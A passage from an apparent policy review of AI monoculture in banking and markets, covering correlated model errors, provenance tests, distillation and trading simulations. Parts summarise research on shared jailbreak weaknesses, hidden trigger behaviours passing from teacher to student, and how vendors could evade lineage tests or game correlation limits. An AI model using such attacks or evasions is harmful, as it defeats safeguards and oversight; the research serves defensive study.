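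Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases were passing to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions. But they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models' remaining influence was indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence that the models' biases don't influence people, because the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The community was also much more accurate than the models, so its members had little reason to defer to them, and in early 2023 they could not have consulted these particular models, which came out later. A loan officer with many applications to review may be easier to influence.

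In data from before ChatGPT, human and model biases followed similar patterns across five subject areas, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro infers that the models learned their biases from human writing. If so, replacing AI tools with people would not fully restore independence. But five subject areas are too few for a firm conclusion, and the resemblance disappeared in the later data.

### Similar text and shared failure

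Another group of tests uses requests that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each of more than 70 models 100 such requests, 50 times each. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored pairs of answers for similarity, with a maximum of 1. Answers from different models to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases when advertising an iPhone case. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that these are not a matched baseline, because most of the pairs answer different requests.

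For a fairer comparison than random pairs, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, paired answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests. Models do have favourite ideas. About 80 per cent of 750 answers from 15 models compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither team measured how varied human answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of them.

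These scores would be of little use to a banking supervisor even with a good baseline. Two credit memos could share nearly every sentence but reach opposite recommendations, and two similar memos could both be right.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether ordinary text contains clues to shared failure. They collected answers from 38 models to Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests and ran them through a file-compression program. Such a program saves space when a pattern repeats, so two answers with similar structure take up less space together than two unrelated ones. Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement on scrambled copies of the answers to remove the part of the result that came only from which characters the answers contained. They treat what is left as a sign of how differently the models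 produce text, which they call generative-process diversity, although they cannot observe the process itself.

They then gave the same models ten sets of questions with definite answers. For each pair, they measured how often both models chose the same wrong answer, correcting for chance and for how often the other 36 models chose that answer. Pairs whose text differed more in structure had fewer wrong answers in common. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between structural difference and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten sets. The corrected measure averaged 0.167 in the fifth of pairs most alike in structure and 0.086 in the fifth least alike. Sorting the pairs by similarity of meaning instead gave nearly equal averages of 0.141 and 0.139.

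A supervisor could use this method without access to a model's inner workings, perhaps to choose which pairs to test more thoroughly. But a correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in rank, so the method provides only weak evidence about any two particular tools, too weak to decide a case. The direction of the result also depends on the scrambling step. Without it, pairs that looked more different shared slightly more failures.

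### What would independence look like?

All these studies compare models with an imagined set of independent ones, and the choice of that baseline can determine the result. For example, the two loan tools with 60 shared errors might fail together only because the same applications are hard for both. This would happen if about 167 of the 1,000 applications were hard, and each tool judged every easy one correctly but misjudged 60 per cent of the hard ones, independently of the other tool. Each would then make about 100 errors, and they would share 36 per cent of 167, or about 60. The error correlation would be 0.56 across all applications, as before, but zero among the hard ones.

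Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that this problem can erase or reverse published findings. The critique comes from within the field, since Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study and Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on two employers. They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

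Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and d is higher for easier questions. The function Φ converts the total into a probability. Any correlation that remains after fitting this formula is possible evidence of monoculture. When Jo and colleagues gave every question the same d, the models looked strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. When they let d vary, most of the excess disappeared, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

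Goel and colleagues had concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder, because models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. That check can miss confounding by difficulty. In the loan example, the tools are no more alike than chance on the hard applications, but mixing hard and easy applications produces the whole correlation.

Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows that their method can miss monoculture when it is present, so their first result does not rule it out. Because nobody knows in advance which questions are hard, the method estimates difficulty from how many models fail. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the method treats the shared failures as normal. When the team analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation. It appeared only when they added other companies' models, some of which correctly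 answered questions that OpenAI's models had missed. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, prediction models made of many decision trees, that the team had trained to identify people who earn more than $50,000.

Adding more detail to the baseline does not solve this problem. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some baseline with enough hidden factors will explain all the agreement without any dependence between models. An analyst therefore has to decide, on grounds other than the data, which kinds of agreement to treat as normal. Jo and colleagues recommend using varied models and questions, trying several reasonable baselines, and investigating when the results conflict. In the Hugging Face data, the models fell into two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had made them than to which subjects they were good at, so the team concluded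 that some monoculture exists there. They could not tell whether it exists in the HELM data.

### What this means for a legal threshold

A supervisor who wants to know how often banks will fail together should not adjust for how hard the applications are, because 60 shared errors do the same damage whether they come from a common base model or from hard applications. But difficulty matters a great deal to whether a diversity rule would help. If the applications are hard for every available model, replacing one tool with an unrelated one would still leave about 60 shared errors. If they are hard only for one group of related models, an equally accurate replacement from outside that group could reduce the number towards 10.

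A legal limit on error correlation would also have to fix the mix of cases. The two loan tools get very different results depending on how many easy applications the test includes:

| Applications in the test | Each tool's error rate | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hard | 60% | 0 |
| 167 hard, 167 easy | 30% | 0.43 |
| 167 hard, 833 easy | 10% | 0.56 |
| 167 hard, 1,833 easy | 5% | 0.58 |

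Meng and Chen suggest a ceiling of 0.5 for trading signals. Under that ceiling, the tools would pass the first two tests and fail the others, with no change in their behaviour. A ceiling of 0.6 would have allowed every firm to use the same Llama model, because randomness made its errors correlate at only 0.59 from one run to the next.

A rule could avoid some of these disputes by limiting the number of serious cases on which more than half of a sector's systems fail. Supervisors could count these cases without a theory of what makes models independent. People could still dispute which cases to include, but they would be arguing about which failures harm the public, and supervisors are better placed to judge that. To see whether diversity would help, supervisors could run unrelated models on the cases that most of the systems failed. If those models failed as well, requiring banks to switch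 to them would achieve little.

### A test that a supervisor could run now

No regulator appears to have published a test of this kind, though the computing can be cheap. Spiro spent about $20 to $30 on access to the three models, but assembling good cases and connecting to banks' systems would cost far more.

Leaderboard questions are convenient but have little to do with lending or electricity. A banking supervisor could test models on past loan applications with known outcomes, along with forged documents and rare situations such as a sudden fall in property prices. A grid regulator could use days of unusual weather. Some cases should be new and secret, because models may have seen the old ones. Spiro flagged 27 per cent of the Metaculus questions for that reason. To look for shared vulnerabilities, testers could develop an attack against one bank's system and try it on the others. To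 test for shared reactions, where there may be no right answer, the supervisor could give every system the same news and record what it recommends, how strongly and how soon. Only a simulation could show how the resulting trades would affect one another.

Giving some of the cases to loan officers working separately and without AI would also help. If the officers all misjudged the same applications as the tools, the cases were probably hard; otherwise, the tools may share a blind spot. This comparison does not rely on other AI models to define difficulty, but the supervisor would have to watch the officers work, given what happened when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers.

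People should check how any free-text answers are marked. Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71 per cent correct and a rival 67 per cent, although the rival had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version. The same bias could weaken a bank's safeguards if the bank uses one model to check another.

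The test should cover each bank's deployed system, including its instructions to the model, the documents the system retrieves, its filters and its cut-off scores. Banks with unrelated models could make the same mistake because their systems all retrieve the same faulty credit report, and banks that share a model could reach different decisions because their cut-offs differ. Running the model with and without these additions would show which part causes the overlap. Tieman and Markou also favour comparing complete configurations, but have not yet tested their method on agents that use tools. They ran each model five times on every question, a sensible precaution because a single run can mislead. Models fine-tuned from the same base model need further comparisons, including with the base itself.

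An annual test would soon be out of date. When Schaeffer and colleagues returned to check part of their experiment, developers had withdrawn two of the 15 models. A supervisor could run a short test every quarter and a longer one whenever a widely used model changes. Kim and colleagues want leaderboards to track error correlations continuously, since the answers needed to calculate them are already in the leaderboards' data.

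Firms could lower their error correlation without making anyone safer, most simply by adding mistakes. Suppose each of the two loan tools deliberately misjudges another 100 applications, chosen at random from those it had judged correctly. The error correlation falls from 0.56 to about 0.25, below a ceiling of 0.5. But each tool now makes twice as many errors, and the number of shared errors rises from 60 to about 80. A correlation limit would therefore need to be paired with a minimum standard of accuracy, and the supervisor should also track the number of shared errors.

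Changing the wording of answers would be even easier. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety more than tripled, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Supervisors should therefore score the decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and ignore its wording.

A firm might also learn to recognise test cases and send them to a special model. To make that harder, the supervisor could take real applications from one bank's records, remove the customers' names and run them through the other banks' systems. The first bank would have made its decisions before it knew anyone would compare them.

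## Measuring diversity when models are fine-tuned from the same base

Two tools made from one base model can look different in a behavioural test and still share a dangerous flaw, because fine-tuning changes a model most on the kinds of cases in its new training data. Suppose two of the seven related vendors specialise, one in mortgages and the other in farm loans. Each adjusts a copy of the base model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until the model does better on the vendor's old loan files. The two products may then disagree about ordinary borrowers. But if the base model misreads a certain kind of forged land title, and neither vendor's files contain one, both products may still misread it.

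### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves alone

Full fine-tuning can alter every parameter, usually by a small amount. A popular and cheaper method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and trains a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula. If W₀ is one of the base model's tables of parameters, the finished product uses

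W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two narrow tables that the vendor trains, r is their width and α sets the strength of the add-on. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an add-on of width 8 has about 66,000 numbers, against 16.8 million in the frozen table. If all seven vendors used LoRA this way, each would be selling the whole base model plus an add-on of less than 1 per cent of its size.

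Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, found evidence that unusual errors survive fine-tuning. They compared a Qwen base model with its own fine-tune and with a smaller, separately trained Qwen model. On 40 random multiple-choice questions, the fine-tune matched the base model's answer 32 times and the other model matched it 21 times. They then chose 40 questions that the base model confidently and consistently got wrong, and on which few unrelated models made the same mistake. The fine-tune repeated 39 of the 40 errors and the other model repeated 10. The choice of questions explains part of this gap, because the other model is less likely to share rare mistakes and confident mistakes are more likely to survive fine-tuning. The result still illustrates how an ordinary test can understate what a fine-tune has inherited.

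A supervisor could miss a shared weakness even with a large test. Suppose ten fine-tuned models each assess 10,000 loan applications, of which 9,900 are ordinary and 100 are of a rare type. Each model misjudges 5 per cent of the ordinary ones, independently of the others, and all ten misjudge the same 80 rare ones. The error correlation between any two models is only 0.13, so by the formula for the effective number of models, the ten are equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones. A fraudster who learned about the rare type could still defeat all ten. The supervisor should therefore report results separately for ordinary cases, stressed cases (unusual conditions, such as a sudden fall in property prices) and adversarial cases (inputs designed to cause a mistake).

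### Early tests of shared components

*Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models built from the same parts fail the same people. The researchers divided the rate at which every model failed a person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. In one experiment, they trained simple models on German credit records, giving each model either the same records or a separate sample from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. The two groups had almost identical error rates, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Other datasets gave broadly similar results, with exceptions.

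Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. For a task involving photographs of celebrities, Bommasani and colleagues trained some models from scratch and built others on CLIP, a base model for images. The models trained from scratch made more similar errors, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that CLIP's training on a much larger set of images kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. If they are right, a sector's models could make more varied errors when built on a good common base than when each is trained from scratch on the same narrow dataset.

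The method of adapting the base also mattered. Training only a final layer and leaving the base unchanged made models more alike than full fine-tuning did. But for text, a light method that left 99.92 per cent of the base's parameters unchanged produced outcomes about as similar as full fine-tuning, which can change all of them. A regulator therefore could not measure diversity by counting the parameters that two models share. These experiments used models that are now old and small. The models in each comparison also did different tasks, such as detecting earrings and detecting necklaces, whereas the ten banks' tools all do the same job.

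Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, followed up with a study of commercial products, using an audit of three competing services for each of three tasks, across 11 datasets. On one set of spoken digits, services from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 per cent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 per cent of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9 per cent. This comparison does not account for some recordings being harder than others, so it cannot show how much another supplier would have helped, for the reasons Jo and colleagues later gave. It does show how much a customer relying on three separate companies could overestimate their protection by assuming that errors were independent.

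Improvements to individual services rarely fixed the cases that every service got wrong. When a service improved from one year to the next, only 10 per cent of its newly correct answers were on cases that both rivals had also got wrong, although such cases made up 27 per cent of its earlier errors. Amazon's service for judging the tone of text corrected 303 answers in one dataset between 2020 and 2021, none of them on cases where both rivals had failed.

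### What students inherit from a teacher

A developer can also copy behaviour without copying parameters. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers or from the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next words. The student may have a different base from the teacher, so a register of base models would show no connection between them.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether a common teacher gives students common weaknesses. They took groups of open models and trained each model on text from DeepSeek-R1. For two of the groups, they then continued with text from Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage they searched for the smallest number of distinct attacks that would make every model in the group comply with a harmful request at least once. The averages were:

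| Group | Original models | After the first teacher | After both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

After both rounds, an attacker needed fewer than two attacks on average to defeat all six models in the smaller group. In a third group of ten small models, which had only the first teacher, the measure of collective robustness fell by 15 per cent and the models' average robustness by 5.3 per cent. Testing one model at a time would have missed most of the change.

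Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared the same models before and after training. Further training of any kind can weaken a model's safeguards, so a better control would have been a similar group of models that each had a different teacher. The counts are also upper limits, because a better search might find attacks that work on more models. And a model that complies with harmful requests won't necessarily approve forged loan documents. The results are good evidence that models with separate bases can share weaknesses, but they don't show how often an attack on one bank's tool would work at another.

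Students can also pick up traits that appear nowhere in the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chose the teacher's. The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when their starting points were independent.

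Later researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the LoRA add-on and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the student's instructions. One student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same standing instruction as in training, but in 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent before training. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect with full fine-tuning in a different and much smaller model, so LoRA is not essential.

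Tang and colleagues also revised the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must share a starting point. That paper had argued that the student needs the same internal structures as the teacher to trace a pattern in the numbers back to the same bias. Tang and colleagues found some transfer even between models with different designs and training data, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student's preference for the animal was stronger than that of every comparison student in 97 per cent of runs, and the typical increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, a separate model family, the figures were 14 per cent and 2.5 points.

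Useful skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student with the same base learned from those answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from about 27 to 60 per cent in the most successful version. A student with a different base did not improve.

The method of distillation affects which traits a student model acquires from its teacher. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's text improved on exam questions that the teacher had studied, but barely acquired its hidden tendency to refuse requests containing a trigger. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities acquired that tendency much more strongly. A company that distils a rival's model usually sees only text, while a developer making a smaller version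 of its own model also has the probabilities. Hidden flaws may therefore spread more easily within one developer's range of models than between companies.

Vendors need to do more than read through the training text. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) advises developers who distil from an outside teacher to run adversarial tests on the student model even if the text looks harmless, especially if the two models share a base architecture.

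### Disclosing lineage and checking it

A supervisor can ask vendors for a model's lineage. To be useful, the answer should include the exact version of the base model, any teacher models, the fine-tuning method and any models that the developer merged into the product. Vendors may not know all this, and some have a reason to hide it, since distilling a model without permission can break its developer's terms. Even honest records can be wrong. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports strong statistical evidence that the documentation for a widely studied research model names the wrong version of its training data.

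The most reliable check compares parameters directly. The order of the thousands of units in each layer of a model is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change any answers. Separately trained models have no common order, but a fine-tune normally keeps its parent's. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and check whether the two orders match. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 open models, even though one fine-tune had gone through further training equal to more than a third of its base model's original training.

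A vendor could defeat that test by shuffling the model's units. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that withstands shuffling but has no exact false-alarm rate. Both tests require access to the parameters, which developers of closed models keep secret. Both also treat a distilled model as independent of its teacher if the two started from different random parameters. A vendor could therefore comply with a legal cap based on these tests by distilling the popular model into a less common base, even though the two models might still share weaknesses.

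Other tests need only a model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) checks whether a model is related to another by giving both the same random scraps of text and counting how often they predict the same next word or word fragment. The test treats the two as related if they agree significantly more often than the tested model agrees with any of a set of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the connections it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real ones. When *Witness Overlap* (2026) repeated this method on 176 models, the test missed 14 of 160 related pairs and wrongly connected one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

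Measuring agreement can fail as a test when separately trained models learn from similar data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two models trained separately on two versions of the same dataset agreed on 79.8 per cent of predictions, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned version on only 77.1 per cent. Agreement alone would wrongly suggest that the two separately trained models were more closely related than the model and its fine-tuned version.

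Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this error by looking for traces of the order in which a model was trained on its text. Late text leaves slightly stronger traces than early text, and fine-tunes keep some of that pattern. If the developer shuffled the text at random, an independent model would match the order only by chance. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes, the probability of such a close match by chance was about one in 100 million or lower. The researchers estimate that an audit through a commercial service would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of one OpenAI model. The auditor needs the training order. Most developers keep this order secret, but they could release part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

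*Stemma* uses inherited mistakes to test whether models are related, with questions like the 40 that Zhang and colleagues chose for the Qwen comparison. At a threshold that wrongly connected 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, the test detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs. Suppose a supervisor checks 100 tools against 20 base models and each tool really comes from one of them. At those rates, the supervisor would find about 88 of the 100 true connections and report 19 false ones. At the rates in *Witness Overlap*, the supervisor would find 91 true connections and report about one false one. A supervisor could use either test to decide which vendors to question, but neither test alone would be a fair basis for ordering a bank to replace its tool.

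A model can also have several ancestors if it was made by merging models or by a chain of fine-tunes. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a method for these cases that returns a list of likely ancestors at a chosen confidence level instead of naming a single parent.

Tests for distillation are less mature. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some comparison models on a teacher's reasoning and others without it, then checked which group a suspect resembled. They detected every distilled suspect at a 2 per cent significance level, but tested only one teacher. A developer can also put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into the teacher's text. In *TextSeal* (2026), students trained on watermarked text picked up a detectable trace of all three watermarks tested. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a way to look for the trace using only a model's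 public service, but lists further fine-tuning and rewriting the teacher's text among the things that weaken it. Watermark tests work only if the teacher's developer added a watermark.

Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. both assume that vendors are not trying to evade the test. A legal penalty for sharing a base would give vendors a reason to try, so the test would probably become less accurate.

### Ten suppliers worth 1.6

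Suppose ten banks of equal size each buy a tool from a different vendor, and all ten vendors fine-tuned the same base model. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration, is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. Its value here would be the same as for any market with ten equal suppliers, even though a lineage register would show only one base model. If the tools' errors correlate at 0.6, the effective number of independent tools is about 1.6.

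Moving five of the ten banks to fine-tunes of a second base would raise the effective number to about 2.3 if errors correlate at 0.2 between tools with different bases. If they correlate at 0.6, as they do between tools with the same base, the change would not raise the number at all. This is a realistic possibility, since Kim and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies when scoring résumés. A lineage rule therefore helps only to the extent that errors correlate less across lineages than within them. Nobody seems to have published either correlation for the tools that banks or grid operators use, and the gap between them may differ between ordinary and rare cases.

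### Lineage or behaviour as the legal test

Lineage has practical advantages as a legal standard. A bank can ask about a model's lineage before signing a contract, and the answer does not depend on which test cases a supervisor picks or what other banks buy later. But a rule based only on lineage would penalise fine-tunes that behave differently, as some CLIP models did, and approve unrelated models that make the same mistakes, as the commercial speech services did.

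Behaviour is closer than lineage to what a regulator cares about, but a behavioural test covers only the cases someone thought to include. If ten tools share a flaw with an unknown trigger, the supervisor may run thousands of cases without finding it. Knowing the tools' lineage would alert the supervisor to the risk of such a flaw, and would still be useful after one is found. Nikolić and colleagues point out that when an audit finds a problem in a base model, an organisation needs to know which of its other models came from that base. A supervisor with a lineage register could warn every affected bank the same day.

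A rule could use lineage to decide how much testing a tool needs. Tools with a common base or teacher model would need testing on more stressed and adversarial cases, and a bank could keep its tool if the results differed enough from those of related tools. Tools with no known connection would still need a shorter test, because separate lineages can share errors too. This would be less rigid than a ban on common bases, but tools that passed could still share a flaw that nobody had tested for.

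Unannounced updates complicate both approaches. A company that hosts a model can change it without changing its name, and a vendor can move its product to a new base between one annual report and the next. The bank's tool could then share a base with its rivals' tools without any change to the bank's contract. A rule could require notice of changes and an identifier for each version. Banks could also ask the model the same short list of questions every day, including some it usually gets wrong, and investigate if the answers shift. Random variation would cause some false alarms, and the questions could miss a change that affected only rare cases.

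Closed weights make the bank more dependent on the developer. A supervisor can test the finished tool through its ordinary interface, but Zhang and colleagues' method requires the source model's probabilities to prepare the questions, and Kuditipudi and colleagues' method requires the training order. The developer could run the test itself or let an auditor run it in confidence. Financial supervisors generally have no authority over AI developers, so they might have to require banks to secure this cooperation by contract, which a small bank would struggle to do.

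The right measure also depends on the type of failure. Lineage and behaviour are weak indicators of outage risk, since only four of the seven related tools depend on the developer's servers. The supervisor needs a list of the servers, cloud companies and networks that each tool relies on, and a test of how quickly each bank can switch to an alternative.

Regulators can use lineage to identify tools that may share a vulnerability, and adversarial tests to check whether a known attack works on several of them. The register must include teacher models as well as base models, given what Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found.

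To judge whether tools are likely to react the same way, the supervisor should rely mainly on how they behave under stressed conditions, because tools with separate bases can all recommend selling on the same morning, and even tools fine-tuned from one base may differ in what they recommend.

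## Simulations of markets and power grids run by similar AI agents

Researchers have started putting AI models into small artificial markets to study the feedback between trades and prices. If two banks' tools both sell on bad news, for example, their sales can push down a price that both tools then read. A test that only gives both tools the same news cannot show what happens next. Some of the artificial markets were calmer than markets of human traders and some were more volatile, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers let the AI traders see.

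### Traders with private information

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a herding experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. (Hansen and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve system, but their paper does not give its official view.) An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private signal, white or blue, which points to the true value 70 per cent of the time. Traders act one at a time in groups of eight and see all earlier trades. Before each trade, they state what they would do with each signal. A trader who would buy on either signal after a run of purchases by others is ignoring private information to follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee call this herding, and they do not use the term for every case in which many traders make the same trade at once.

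The experiment has two versions. In one, the price fully reflects the information in every trade, so traders always do best to follow their own signals. In the other, the price-setter assumes only a 15 per cent chance that there is any news and so moves the price too slowly. After several purchases the asset is still underpriced, and buying can be the right choice even for a trader with a bad signal.

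Hansen and Lee ran both versions with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The table gives the average across the models. The human herding rates come from a later draft by Hansen and Lee (2026) with the same title.

| Version | Decisions that followed the private signal: people | Same: AI | Decisions that followed the crowd: people | Same: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
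| Price reflects every trade | 46% | 61% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Price moves too slowly | 51% | 97% | 6.2% | 0% |

The models avoided herding mainly because they gave little weight to other traders' decisions. In one session, four purchases and one sale had raised the price only to about 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, as if nobody had traded. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. In the version where the price reflects every trade, ignoring other traders could lead a model to trade against the crowd by mistake. Once purchases had pushed the price above 70, a model that ignored them would sell whatever its signal. The models traded against the crowd in this way in 9.4 per cent of decisions, about as often as the professionals did.

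When Hansen and Lee told the models at which points herding was profitable, the models herded in 47 per cent of decisions in the slow-price version, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would want to correct a habit of independence that loses this much money, and may do so when it tunes its model.

Hansen and Lee then simulated 100 trades in a row, using the decision rates from the experiment. With the ordinary AI traders, the price moved quickly towards the true value. In the version where herding is never profitable, this happened even when half the traders were human. The tuned traders usually brought the price to the right level even faster. In at least three-quarters of runs, their final pricing error was no more than 0.13, but in the worst run it was 99.99, almost the largest error possible. If the first few signals were wrong,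 the tuned traders followed one another to the wrong price and stayed there. Regulators worry about this pattern, in which results are better on most days but all the traders occasionally fail together.

Herding also returned when Hansen and Lee reversed the colours of the signals. In the slow-price version, the models followed their signals in 98.5 per cent of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad. With the colours reversed, this fell to 51 per cent, even though the instructions explained what each colour meant. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, and Llama 3 began to follow the crowd. Claude 3.7, a newer model from the same company as Claude 3.5, gave much the same answers under both colour schemes.

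The colour test is modest evidence that diversity protects against shared vulnerabilities. If all the traders had used Claude 3.5, every order would have been wrong, while an even split among the four models would have limited those errors to a quarter of orders.

The main result is less relevant to a diversity rule than it first appears, because every trader had a separate signal, so eight copies of one model could make eight partly independent decisions. Real funds mostly read the same prices, company reports and news. If ten identical models received the same bad news, they would all sell without imitating one another, which Hansen and Lee would not count as herding. They acknowledge that their study does not cover the risk of many firms using one model.

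### Traders reading the same news

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied traders who share their information. They asked seven models how much of an asset to buy or sell in each of 64 situations, which differed in the gap between the asset's price and its stated value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each situation. Buying an underpriced asset helps to correct its price, so they subtracted the part of each model's orders that a simple response to the price gap would explain. They then measured how closely the remaining parts moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

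The correlation was higher between more capable models, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by MMLU-Pro, an academic exam, or by users' ratings of the models' answers. Sharing a supplier made no statistically significant difference, consistent with the small effect Kim and colleagues found on one of their two leaderboards. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more suppliers would not address the main cause of the correlation.

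That conclusion is too strong for the data. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. A test with so few pairs could easily miss a real effect. The 21 pairs also overlap, because each model appears in six of them, and this makes the link with capability look more certain than it is. The remaining part of an order is also not necessarily a mistake, since two good models' orders will correlate if both respond sensibly to an analyst's warning.

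The variance of a single model's remaining orders was 0.021. Averaging across more models could reduce it to no lower than 0.010, the risk floor for this group. By the formula for the effective number of models, the seven were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding similar models could not raise that number above about 2.1. Averaging five answers from each model removed some of its randomness, so the models' single decisions would probably correlate less.

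Correlated traders did no harm as long as their information was good. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders placed random orders. The others were copies of one language model, which could see recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and an imperfect estimate of the true value. The price stayed closer to the true value as the researchers replaced more of the random traders with AI. They found this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, each in a separate market. When all the traders were AI, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders in response to a given gap.

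Every trader then received the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and that traders should use a lower one. If the asset was worth 120, a trader who accepted this would aim for a price of roughly 92 to 96. The average pricing error grew with the share of AI traders, and in a market made up entirely of AI it reached five to seven times the error with random traders alone. Only 54 per cent of Haiku's orders, 68 per cent of Gemini's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's pushed the price in the right direction, compared with all of their orders when the comments were neutral.

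A mixture of models might not have helped much, since all three failed when tested separately, but Ross and colleagues did not run one. They do give a formula for what mixing could achieve. Divide the variance of a model's remaining orders into a part F that it shares only with its own family of models, a part E that it shares with every trader because they face the same conditions, and an individual part I. The correlations are

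same family: (F + E) / (F + E + I)

different families: E / (F + E + I)

If the three parts are equal, the correlation is 0.67 within a family and 0.33 between families. Replacing one family with many would then raise the limit on the effective number of models from 1.5 to 3. A news story that everyone reads increases E, the part shared across families. If E is four times as large as each of the other parts, the same change raises the limit only from 1.2 to 1.5. A supervisor worried about false news might therefore achieve more by checking that firms use separate data sources than by checking that they use separate models.

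The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of a false story. The comments told the traders what to do as well as what to think, so the experiment partly tested whether the models would obey them. Nobody in the market could check the claim and profit by buying the underpriced asset. Ross and colleagues also ran each condition only three times.

### A mixture that produced bubbles

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested what happens when different models trade in the same market. They used a laboratory game from 2008 in which six participants forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods and earn more for accurate forecasts. Higher forecasts mean more demand, so the forecasts determine the price:

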